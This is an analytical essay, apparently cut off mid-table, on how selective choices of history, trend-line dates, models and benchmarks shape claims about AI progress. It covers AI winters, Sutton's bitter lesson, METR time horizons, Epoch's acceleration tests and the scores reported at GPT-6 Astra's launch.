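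### The winter that Haigh accepts

Haigh has no doubt that the later winter happened. At a 1984 conference, the Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which every AI company failed, funding vanished, and researchers hurriedly renamed their projects. Haigh thinks this is more or less what happened by the end of the decade. Companies that had bought expert systems found that they needed new experts to maintain them. By 1989 the computer maker DEC, whose expert systems were the most widely publicised, had 59 technical staff maintaining them. DARPA gave up its flagship self-driving vehicle project at the end of 1987. No AI researcher won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, between 1995 and 2010.

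The evidence for this winter is more varied than for the first, since it includes companies, government programmes and prizes. But Haigh also uses the Ngram Viewer here, and it may mislead in the opposite direction. By 2010 the phrase "artificial intelligence" was less than a third as common as at its peak, but researchers had kept working on neural networks (programs that learn by adjusting the connections between simple units) under names such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition". Some of the apparent decline was therefore a change of label, as McDermott had predicted.

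Teaching doesn't fit a simple story of decline either. The ACM's 1968 model curriculum had 22 courses, only one of them on AI, and it was an advanced elective. A 1988 task force made AI and robotics one of nine core areas of computer science, and a 1991 curriculum included the subject for all students. If the spread of teaching is evidence against a winter in the 1970s, it should also be evidence against one around 1990. Haigh acknowledges that the fall in discussion probably understates how well AI survived in teaching and research, and that it may not reflect experience outside Britain and the United States. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

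### Choosing among historians

Other writers divide the period differently. Katz, a critic of AI's "standard story", describes optimism in the 1960s followed by a single winter starting in the late 1980s. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, place the main loss of funding in the 1980s. They call this the second winter, but they don't treat the first as a separate period.

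| Account | The 1970s | The later slump |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, as quoted by Haigh | Winter from 1974 to 1980 | Winter from 1987 to 1993 |
| Haigh | Steady growth in the community | About two decades from the late 1980s |
| The standard story, according to Katz | No separate winter | Starts in the late 1980s |
| Koch and Peterson | Part of one era, 1955 to 1987 | Funding falls in the 1980s, then a new era runs from 1987 to 2011 |

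Koch and Peterson call the years from 1987 to 2011 "the benchmarking era". The American government pushed researchers to measure their progress on practical tasks, and Koch and Peterson argue that this prepared the way for the later success of deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. In their account, the field learned how to make measurable progress during the two decades that Haigh calls a slump.

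An essayist who isn't a historian has to choose among these accounts. Political scientists face the same problem when they test theories against events they know from historians' books, because historians disagree about what happened and their books contain implicit theories about which events matter. Lustick (1996), in *History, Historiography, and Political Science*, warned that researchers tend to find the accounts that fit their own theory more convincing, and then test the theory against a history that already assumes something like it. Lustick's remedy is to study the patterns in what historians have written, rather than treat any one account as the past itself. Møller (2019), in *Feet of Clay*, found that political scientists still often used historians' work in a "nonchalant or superficial way".

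The choice affects predictions about AI. A writer who counts two winters can describe a cycle and say that a third is due, but counting only the later one leaves a single boom and bust, which isn't enough to establish a cycle or its length. Even two winters would be weak evidence, since conditions have changed. According to Haigh, early AI was vulnerable because it depended on a few laboratories, expensive computers and government sponsors, and produced little that anyone could sell. His later column *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, describes today's AI as mostly commercial, funded by investors and widely used by large technology companies. Investors can lose confidence too, so the failure of the expert-system companies is a closer precedent than the events of 1974.

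Quoting Haigh on the 1970s as proof that AI has always advanced steadily would also be selective. In the later column, he says that disappointment was the main theme of AI's history before the 2010s, apart from the brief success of expert systems, and he calls large language models "engines of bullshit".

### Sutton's bitter lesson

The best-known account of AI's history as a victory for computing power is a two-page essay by Richard Sutton, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from rewards. People still turn to it for guidance. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* describes rereading the essay to prepare for teaching.

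Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods that make use of computation have proved the most effective by a large margin. He attributes this to computation getting steadily cheaper, while researchers work as though the amount available were fixed. They build their own knowledge of a subject into a system, which is satisfying and helps at first, but then stops producing improvements and can even hold back progress. The breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search (examining huge numbers of possibilities) or learning. Sutton calls the lesson bitter because the approach that succeeds is not the one researchers preferred.

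He offers four cases:

- **Chess.** Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997 through massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game.
- **Go.** The same thing happened about twenty years later, with a larger role for learning through self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself.
- **Speech recognition.** In a DARPA competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Deep learning later relied on human knowledge even less.
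- **Computer vision.** Researchers once told programs to look for edges or particular shapes, but neural networks that learn from images perform much better.

Sutton introduces these cases as some of the most prominent examples of researchers learning the lesson late. He is open about how he chose them, but choosing them this way guaranteed that every case would fit the lesson. He doesn't list the cases where methods that relied on computing power did worse than the alternatives, so his examples can't show how often such methods do better.

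The cases also support different parts of his claim. Deep Blue used special hardware and relied little on learning. The losing researchers complained that brute-force search was not a general strategy, and Haigh largely agrees, writing that AI eventually mastered chess only through techniques with little relevance to other tasks. Chess is therefore good evidence for the value of computation but weaker evidence for that of general methods.

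### What a longer list would include

Some of the cases Sutton left out would have supported his argument. Cyc, the most ambitious AI project of the 1980s, tried to give a computer common sense by having people enter everyday knowledge by hand. According to Haigh, 400 researchers and more than $500 million went into Cyc, which now has 30 million rules but never achieved its grand vision. Expert systems, whose makers wrote down specialists' rules one by one, also fit Sutton's pattern.

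Other cases fit less well. Early researchers hoped that general reasoning methods built around search would work across many tasks, but the number of possible steps grew so quickly that computers couldn't cope. Haigh reports that AI insiders' histories agree that researchers then turned from reasoning to representing knowledge. In 1983 Elaine Rich, who wrote a leading textbook, named "intelligence requires knowledge" as one of the few firm results of the field's first twenty years. She drew almost the opposite lesson from Sutton's because her history ended 36 years earlier.

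In the same year, DARPA bet heavily on better hardware with its Strategic Computing Initiative, assuming that existing methods in vision, language and expert systems would be ready for large-scale use once computers improved. Speech recognition progressed well, but other projects were disappointing.

Sutton has answers to both cases. The early searchers had too little computing power, and many of DARPA's projects relied on hand-written knowledge, which doesn't improve much on a faster machine. These answers are reasonable, but they make the lesson harder to apply, because someone choosing a method needs to know whether it will improve with more computation before that computation is available. Rich's textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences because earlier attempts had failed. By 1988, as Katz recounts, the AI researcher Seymour Papert was describing a popular story in which powerful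 computers had rescued them. Papert thought computing power had played some part, but that the enthusiasm also needed a sociological explanation. Neural networks did not dominate AI until more than twenty years later.

### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton's essay about a week later in *A Better Lesson*. His main objection is that successful systems still depend on human expertise, but in a different part of the work. Image labelling became a celebrated success of deep learning through convolutional networks, whose structure people designed to recognise an object anywhere in a picture. Brooks estimates that having a network learn this ability would make training many orders of magnitude more expensive. People also choose the rest of the network's structure, plan its training and label its data. Brooks calls leaving out this work "sleight of hand".

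Brooks also thinks some systems fail because they lack built-in knowledge. One network read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because they know stop signs are red and they recognise red in different kinds of light. He argues that collecting and labelling enough images to teach a network this would be another way of building in human knowledge.

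Sutton had already acknowledged that vision networks use convolution and a few other built-in assumptions. He and Brooks agree that people designed some of the networks' structure, but disagree about how much that matters. A commenter on Brooks's reply suggested that both were right, because learned features had outperformed hand-designed ones, but networks would still benefit from built-in constraints that rule out only wrong answers.

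Sutton and Brooks also judge success differently. Sutton asks which method performs best, while Brooks wants to count everything a method uses, including human effort, money and energy. He notes that a self-driving car needs about 2,500 watts for computing and a human brain needs 20. The historical record may favour Sutton partly because of how the field measures success. According to Koch and Peterson, benchmarking led researchers to focus on predictive accuracy at the expense of qualities such as efficiency and explainability. When accuracy is the only measure, a method that improves it by using more computation is not penalised for the extra computation.

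Brooks warned that progress in chips was slowing, which poses a different problem for Sutton because his explanation depends on computation becoming cheaper. Developers can make up for slower chips by spending more, and Haigh reports that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, but companies can't increase their spending forever.

### Whether a counterexample can refute a long-run claim

AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins that DeepMind presented in 2020, is a strong candidate for a counterexample to the history of AI as the victory of computing power. It used plenty of computation, but it was far from a general method. Its designers built knowledge of geometry and evolution into the network and trained it on structures that experimenters had worked out over decades.

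A defender of Sutton can point out that he expects built-in knowledge to help in the short term, so a specialised system that leads today is consistent with the lesson as long as a more general one overtakes it later. Protein structure prediction and computer vision both show signs of this. AlphaFold 3, published in 2024, dropped some of its predecessor's specialised design, though it still learned from experimental structures. The vision transformer, introduced in 2020, omits most of the convolutional structure that Sutton and Brooks discussed and works well when trained on enough images.

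This defence is fair, but it needs a time limit. Without one, Sutton's supporters could explain away any specialised system by saying that it hasn't been beaten yet. Sutton writes that massively more computation becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. His own examples took far longer, since computers beat the best Go players about twenty years after they beat the best chess players. A company that needs a working product next year may be right to build in everything its experts know, even if Sutton is right about the next twenty years.

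Writers can even cite the same case for and against Sutton's lesson. Sutton cites Go in support, but a 2020 company blog post excerpted by afairless (2021), in *What I Read*, calls the AlphaGo family of programs a "remarkable exception" to the trends in his essay. The programs used large-scale search and self-play, as Sutton says, but the first of them also learned from human games, and people designed all of them. Counting cases won't settle much until both sides agree on what makes a method general.

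### Twenty years of computer-vision papers

Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, tried a more systematic approach. They randomly sampled 200 papers a year, from 2005 to 2024, from CVPR, a major computer-vision conference. Three language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) used each paper's title and abstract to score it from 0 to 10 on how far it favoured learning over engineering, search over hand-made rules of thumb, methods that scale with computation, general methods over specific ones, and fundamental principles over imitation of human thinking.

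The scores for learning and scaling rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020. The score for search did not rise similarly, although Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that matter most. Yousefi and Collins suggest this could change with systems such as OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that uses extra computation while producing an answer.

They also tested whether papers with higher total scores received more citations. The table groups their yearly results into five-year periods.

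| Years | Average share of the variation in citations that the score explains | Lowest and highest year |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2009 | 1.7% | 0.3% and 5.0% |
| 2010–2014 | 1.2% | 0.0% and 3.0% |
| 2015–2019 | 10.4% | 2.1% and 17.0% |
| 2020–2024 | 5.2% | 0.2% and 9.2% |

The link was strongest in 2017, when each extra point on the 50-point total went with about 20% more citations. Yousefi and Collins conclude that the score became more predictive over time and say that it explained over 15% of the variation in some later years, but in their table only 2015 passes 15%. The link later weakened, and in 2021 it disappeared. When they analysed the five scores separately, papers that favoured search received significantly fewer citations in every year from 2016 to 2021. They advise caution about these results because the scores overlap.

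The random sample is an improvement on four hand-picked cases because nobody chose the papers to fit the lesson. But the study covers only computer vision, which was already one of Sutton's four examples, so it can't show whether the lesson holds in other fields.

No human experts checked the scores, and the models largely disagreed about fundamental principles. The scoring instructions listed neural networks and deep learning as examples of learning, so a rising learning score may mean little more than that deep learning became popular. The instructions also listed gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, as an example of search, which makes the flat search score hard to interpret.

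The bigger problem is that the study measures what researchers worked on and cited, while Sutton's claim is about which methods perform best. Researchers may have adopted deep learning because it worked better, but papers can also be cited because their topic is fashionable. A direct test of Sutton's claim would compare how competing methods performed as computation increased, in fields chosen without knowing which methods had won.

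### Whether language models fit the lesson

Many people think large language models have settled the argument. The blogger linwk20 writes in *Re-reading The Bitter Lesson* that their success has already proved Sutton right. Sutton was less sure. In a September 2025 podcast interview, quoted by Rogers (2026) in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, he called it "an interesting question" and said that language models clearly use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge.

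Rogers distinguishes a "hard" reading of the lesson, that scale is all anyone needs, from a "soft" one, that methods relying on human knowledge have historically lost to methods relying on computation. Language models are a problem for the hard reading because developers have to increase data along with computation, and most of the data come from people. The models also do worse on material unlike their training data.

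Whether language models support the soft reading depends on whose knowledge counts. Sutton criticises researchers for building their own understanding of a subject into their programs. The developers of language models mostly don't write rules of grammar or lists of facts, so in that sense the models support the reading. But the models learn from text in which millions of other people recorded what they know. Rogers thinks this makes language unlike chess or Go, where a program can produce as much experience as it needs by playing. She argues that artificial text can teach a model the form of a summary, for example, but can't supply new facts about the world. Her argument is weaker for mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check an answer without a person, much as it can tell who has won a game.

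The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computation combined with general methods keeps winning, but asks which range of problems this holds for. Sutton's four cases come from games and perception. In games the rules decide who won, and in speech and vision researchers can compare a system's answers with human labels. Success in these areas gives some reason to expect success on other problems with plentiful data and clear scores, but much less reason where data are scarce or people disagree about what a good answer is.

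## Choosing the data points and dates of a trend line

A writer drawing a trend line has to choose which measurements to plot, though this seems to leave less freedom than writing history, where the writer must also decide when a period began and ended. Two essayists can take different doubling times from the same published table, make no arithmetic mistakes, and produce forecasts of next year's AI abilities that differ by a factor of five.

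### How a curve gives a doubling time

Something that grows exponentially multiplies by the same factor in every period of equal length. If it starts at h₀ and doubles every D days, its value after t days is

h = h₀ × 2^(t/D)

Taking logarithms turns this curve into a straight line:

log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + t/D

An analyst plots the base-2 logarithm of each measurement against its date and fits the line with the smallest sum of squared errors. The slope is the number of doublings per day, and one divided by the slope is the doubling time, D. With only two measurements, D is the number of days between them divided by the number of doublings.

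The best-known doubling times in AI come from METR (2026), a non-profit research group that tests AI systems. METR gives each system 228 tasks, estimates how long each task would take a skilled person, and fits a curve relating that time to the system's chance of completing the task. The system's 50% time horizon is the task time at which that chance is 50%.

*Time Horizon 1.1*, which METR published in January 2026, lists a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the 14 March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025. That is about 6.5 doublings in 986 days, or one every 151 days. Starting instead from the 6 November 2023 version of GPT-4, which has a horizon of 3.6 minutes, gives one doubling every 116 days. GPT-4 barely improved on this measure between March and November, so the later start removes eight months but almost none of the growth.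 METR fits its lines through more systems than this, so each one matters less, but points near the ends of a line still affect its slope more than points in the middle.

### Three start dates from one table

METR reports three doubling times from its new estimates, depending on the year the fit begins. The last two columns below apply each one to Opus 4.5's 320 minutes.

| Fit begins in | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after one year | Horizon after two years |
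|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | 19 hours | 70 hours |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | 37 hours | 255 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | 93 hours | 1,610 hours |

The forecasts range from about half a working week to more than two weeks after one year, and from less than two weeks to about 40 weeks after two years. METR has published both figures for how quickly AI's time horizon doubles, every six or seven months and every three months. An essayist who gives only one of them quotes METR correctly but doesn't tell readers that the other exists.

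Both of the extreme figures have weaknesses. METR didn't retest any systems from before 2023 on its new tasks, so the first three points in the series from 2019 (GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5) come from older estimates. The fit from 2024 uses the fewest systems. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023, but none for the doubling time since 2024.

Writers can also attach a doubling time to the wrong years. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) write in the abstract of *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the 50% horizon doubled roughly every seven months between 2023 and 2026. Seven months is METR's figure for the period since 2019, as they correctly explain later in the paper. The mistake here makes progress look slower, because doubling every seven months gives growth of about 35 times over three years, while METR's own figure for the period since 2023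 gives about 330 times.

Shorter periods can produce even more dramatic numbers. Akimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, a personal blog, fitted the six months to February 2026 and got a doubling time of 45.5 days. At that rate, Opus 4.5's horizon would reach nearly 1,400 hours in a year. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's data can show a trend over several years but are too noisy to show one over shorter periods. A main author on the original time-horizon research, writing for METR (2026), also thinks that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

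The estimate for a later record-setting system shows how noisy these measurements are. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, roughly ten weeks after Opus 4.5. The three doubling times in the table would have predicted about 7, 8 and 9 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, which includes all three predictions. The 12-hour estimate therefore doesn't establish that the fastest trend was right or that growth was speeding up again. The interval was so wide because the system had solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so METR couldn't set a useful upper limit on its ability.

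In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting, which it explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026). A penalty term had made the curves too shallow, which tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong systems and lower those of weak ones. The correction reduced recent values by up to 20%. This makes growth look only slightly slower, because a 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling from a series that spans more than six doublings.

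Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. Akimov reports that METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 had fallen to 122.6 days by 20 February, before the correction, and the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic estimated about four months in May and June. These estimates are much closer to the table's middle row than to its bottom row.

It may be impossible to tell which of the three one-year forecasts was best. All three are above 16 hours, and in May 2026 METR added a warning to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

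### When a late start is justified

Starting a trend line in 2024 may be the right choice. If growth changed pace that year, older points reflect conditions that no longer hold, and including them makes a forecast worse. A plausible cause of such a change is the arrival of "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, in September 2024, and other developers soon released their own.

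Almost any noisy series has a stretch where the points happen to rise faster. An analyst who looks at the chart, picks the start of the steepest stretch and announces a change of pace is using the same data to choose the date and to support the claim. A fair test has to account for the analyst's freedom to put the break anywhere.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, ran a test of this kind on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale. It began with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It then fitted two lines to those records, one straight and one that could bend once. Epoch tried 5,000 dates for the bend and kept the one that gave the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The index rose by about 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after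 it, or 1.85 times as fast.

A line that can bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard scores that reward a close fit but penalise every extra parameter. The bent line scored better (lower) on both, with 43.6 against 48.8 on AIC and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC. Epoch converts the BIC difference into a Bayes factor of 5.7, meaning the data are about 5.7 times as likely under the bent line as under the straight one. For a reader who initially thought the two lines equally likely, that implies about 85% confidence in the bent one.

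Epoch also resampled its frontier points 2,000 times. The bent line had the better AIC score in 90% of the resampled datasets and the better BIC score in about 80%. The size of the speed-up is less certain, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1 times. Epoch didn't test a curve that accelerates smoothly, so its result doesn't show that the speed-up was sudden.

The date is also slightly odd if reasoning models caused the bend. The 90% interval for the bend ends on 19 August 2024, more than three weeks before o1-preview came out. This may be because Epoch required the two halves of its line to meet, so the line could bend but couldn't jump. If reasoning models produced a sudden improvement in the autumn, the line could only approximate it by bending earlier.

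Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind the index in an earlier paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They also found a break in April 2024, with growth 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just below the doubling they had set as their threshold for detecting an acceleration. When they ran their detector on artificial data with no acceleration, it still reported one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it to flag possible changes for further investigation. Epoch's later comparison of the two lines is stricter, so the 38% doesn't apply to it directly. But the two studies share a method and much of their data, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

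Ho and colleagues are also unusually open about choosing a date for effect. To show that simple extrapolation can fail, they forecast progress from the start of September 2024, and the forecast turned out slightly too low. They explain that they deliberately chose the moment when reasoning models arrived, which made it about the worst possible starting point.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more thorough test. It covers four measures: the capabilities index, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics score, and WeirdML, which gives models unusual machine-learning problems and five attempts to submit working code. The researchers compared eight kinds of curve on each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a definite date. They fitted each curve to the early data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added the next observation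 and repeated the process. They chose the six-month period in advance.

They also selected the data points in four ways. In one, they used only record-setting models, and in another, the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In the other two, they converted the records into daily values, partly because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. Their main conclusions were the same each time.

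Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A separate trend line for reasoning models fit best, with a one-off jump and then growth two to three times as fast as for other models. WeirdML showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers have concentrated their training. Epoch warns that progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

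This is good support for starting a line in 2024 when the subject is programming or mathematics. It doesn't establish 88.6 days as the right doubling time, because several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well and Epoch couldn't determine a precise rate. A line that begins in January 2024 also includes the jump. If part of that improvement happened only once, extending the line treats it as growth that will recur every year.

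### Which systems are on the chart

The choice of systems can change a trend as much as the choice of dates, as shown by an older dispute over training compute, the amount of calculation used to produce an AI system. In 2018 OpenAI's *AI and Compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and the Go program AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI had selected systems that were relatively well known, used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough information to estimate their compute.

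In 2022 Jaime Sevilla and colleagues published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which covered 123 milestone systems. They found that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. In a separate group of very large systems that began to appear in late 2015, it doubled about every ten months.

A doubling time of 3.4 months means growth of about 11.5 times a year, compared with 4 times for six months and 2.3 times for ten. Over five years, doubling every 3.4 months would multiply compute by about 200,000, while doubling every six months would multiply it by about 1,000. The two analyses differed somewhat in scope, because one followed the largest training runs and the other followed important systems in general. OpenAI's line also ended close to AlphaGo Zero, which used an exceptional amount of compute for 2017, and a record-breaking final point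 makes a line steeper. An essayist who extended that line through the following years would have expected far more growth than occurred.

Epoch, which Sevilla directs, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five each year, or doubling every five to six months. It counted a model as frontier if it was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. Analysts who apply a rule like this don't have to decide which systems were important, and others can repeat the calculation, though the rule can still be a poor choice for some questions.

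METR's chart doesn't follow such a rule. METR has limited capacity and prioritizes evaluations that help assess the risks of autonomous AI, so it tells readers not to treat the chart as a complete record of the most capable models. When METR last updated its list, it named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models without a time horizon. In January it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models on its earlier chart. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed major changes to the software around them, and the rest had been too far behind the best systems to affect the trend. These reasons are sensible, but leaving out a model that set a record would still change the trend line.

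Unreleased systems raise the same problem. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the newest evidence of a change in the pace of progress. METR staff studied the company's internal data for eleven weeks and estimated that, on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

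The estimate depends on which models are included. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic had previously given a figure of 1.7, and that METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's figure falls to 1.4 when models from every developer are included, and ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across other choices in the analysis. METR says the gap between 1.4 and 1.9 could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

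Someone looking only at public models could see one big jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change in the rate of progress. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, considers that reading impossible once unreleased models are included. He may be right, and leaving out a company's best systems would be a strange way to measure how fast it is advancing. But the comparison is fair only if the analyst treats earlier years the same way. If old models are plotted by public release date and new ones by the date their training finished, the line gets steeper without any change in progress. METR did identify one unreleased model from 2022, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

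Readers can't check much of this themselves, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Infobae adds that METR thinks growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the acceleration comes from the period METR chose for comparison.

### Choosing events: Kurzweil's milestones

A chart of historical events gives its author even more freedom, because the author decides what counts as an event. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) includes one of the most famous charts of accelerating change, which plots milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line, with the gaps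 between milestones shrinking towards the present.

Critics object that recent events are easier to list. Suppose a writer names one milestone each from 1,600, 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years ago. Each gap is half the age of the earlier milestone, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. Even if milestones had happened at a constant rate, a writer could produce this list by knowing as much about the last 50 years as about the 50 before them, the 100 before those, and so on. A historian with the same habits in 1900 would have found the gaps shrinking towards 1900.

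Kurzweil responded by plotting fifteen lists from different sources, including *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. This addresses the suspicion that he picked events to suit himself, but not the objection about recent events, because the people who compiled the lists all lived at about the same time and would share the bias. That objection doesn't show that change has failed to accelerate, though. A better test would be to follow a quantity that people can measure the same way in every period, such as the amount of computing a dollar buys.

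### Choosing what to measure

Even METR's horizons measure slightly different things in different versions of its test. For the January 2026 version, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because estimates for older models went down and those for newer ones went up. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of updating them without rigid selection criteria.

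The tasks come from two existing collections, HCAST and RE-Bench, and a set of shorter tasks that METR wrote. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR designed them to be self-contained, with clear goals and automatic scoring. A small group of tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because this removed a few optimisation problems on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks.

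METR also found similar exponential trends outside software, but with very different horizons. It expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. Margondai and colleagues describe the doubling rates as broadly similar across nine benchmark domains. These findings somewhat weaken the charge that METR chose the one field where AI is improving quickly. But all these domains have benchmarks, so they exclude work that nobody knows how to score.

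Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and the people who set the human times were a small, biased sample. METR agrees that its tasks are tidier than real jobs. It had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

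These problems affect the size of a horizon more than its growth. If METR's human times were all double their true values, every horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time wouldn't change. Errors concentrated in the longest tasks are more serious, because only recent systems can complete them. In a March analysis, METR suggested that correcting for noise in the estimated task lengths could lower the best systems' 50% horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

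In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the benchmark with figures from inside AI companies. He reports that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from capabilities scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

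The gap is a good reason not to read METR's chart as a description of what AI can do in an office, but it is less useful as evidence about how fast AI is improving. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so at four months each, real work would be 20 months behind the benchmark if both grew at the same rate. Naam's more important claim is that the rates differ, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. But that is only a few months of data from one company. People also tend to give better systems harder work, so a ten-minute task in October could be more difficult than one in June. A sceptic who relies on this window takes the same kind of risk as an enthusiast who fits a line to METR's last six months.

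The choice of dates can also change which of two prices seems to fall faster, even when every figure is accurate. In *The Price of Intelligence*, published in August 2026, Zhu shows this reversal in two AI price series when the window grows from seven months to thirteen. In an invented example, one price falls from $10 to $2 in six months and then to $1.60 over the next seven. Another falls from $10 to $8 and then to $4 over the same two periods. In the last seven months, the first price falls by 20% and the second by 50%. Over the full thirteen months, the first falls by 84% and the second by 60%.

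## Choosing which tests and scores to report

Every point on a chart of AI progress is a score, and whoever produced it chose a benchmark, a version of the model, a rule for marking the results and a harness, which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during a test. They also chose what to compare the result with. Even reasonable choices can change the score greatly.

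### One launch, many scores

OpenAI began releasing its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, highlights scores of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A long table on the same page includes less impressive results. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, Astra scored 61.2, barely above its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 60.9, and below three models from OpenAI's rival Anthropic. On Humanity's Last Exam, Astra scored 57.2%, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

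OpenAI deserves credit for printing both sets of scores, which give opposite impressions of its progress. But it also chose which rows to include in the table, so even the whole table isn't a random sample of what Astra can do.

The choice of benchmark can also determine which company appears to be ahead. Ho and colleagues, whose method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, predicted each model's benchmark scores from a single number for its overall capability. Some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

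OpenAI also revised some of the scores on launch day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. In the first, Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath by 9.8 percentage points. About three hours later it led by 19.6 points, because OpenAI had lowered Fable's score from 87.8% to 78%. OpenAI later raised Fable's score. Other revisions favoured Anthropic by raising two of its models' scores on a healthcare benchmark.

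Astra's rate on an internal hallucination test fell from 4.2% to 2%, then returned to 4.2%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact model version, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, suspected "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They also noticed that OpenAI's technical documentation doesn't say how many items the test has, which makes OpenAI's explanation hard to assess. Chance alone could easily produce a change from 4.2% to 2% on a test with 100 items, but rarely would on one with 1,000.

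### One model under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 gives players no instructions, so they have to work out each game's rules and goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports twelve scores for Astra, from six levels of reasoning effort under two harnesses.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
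|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
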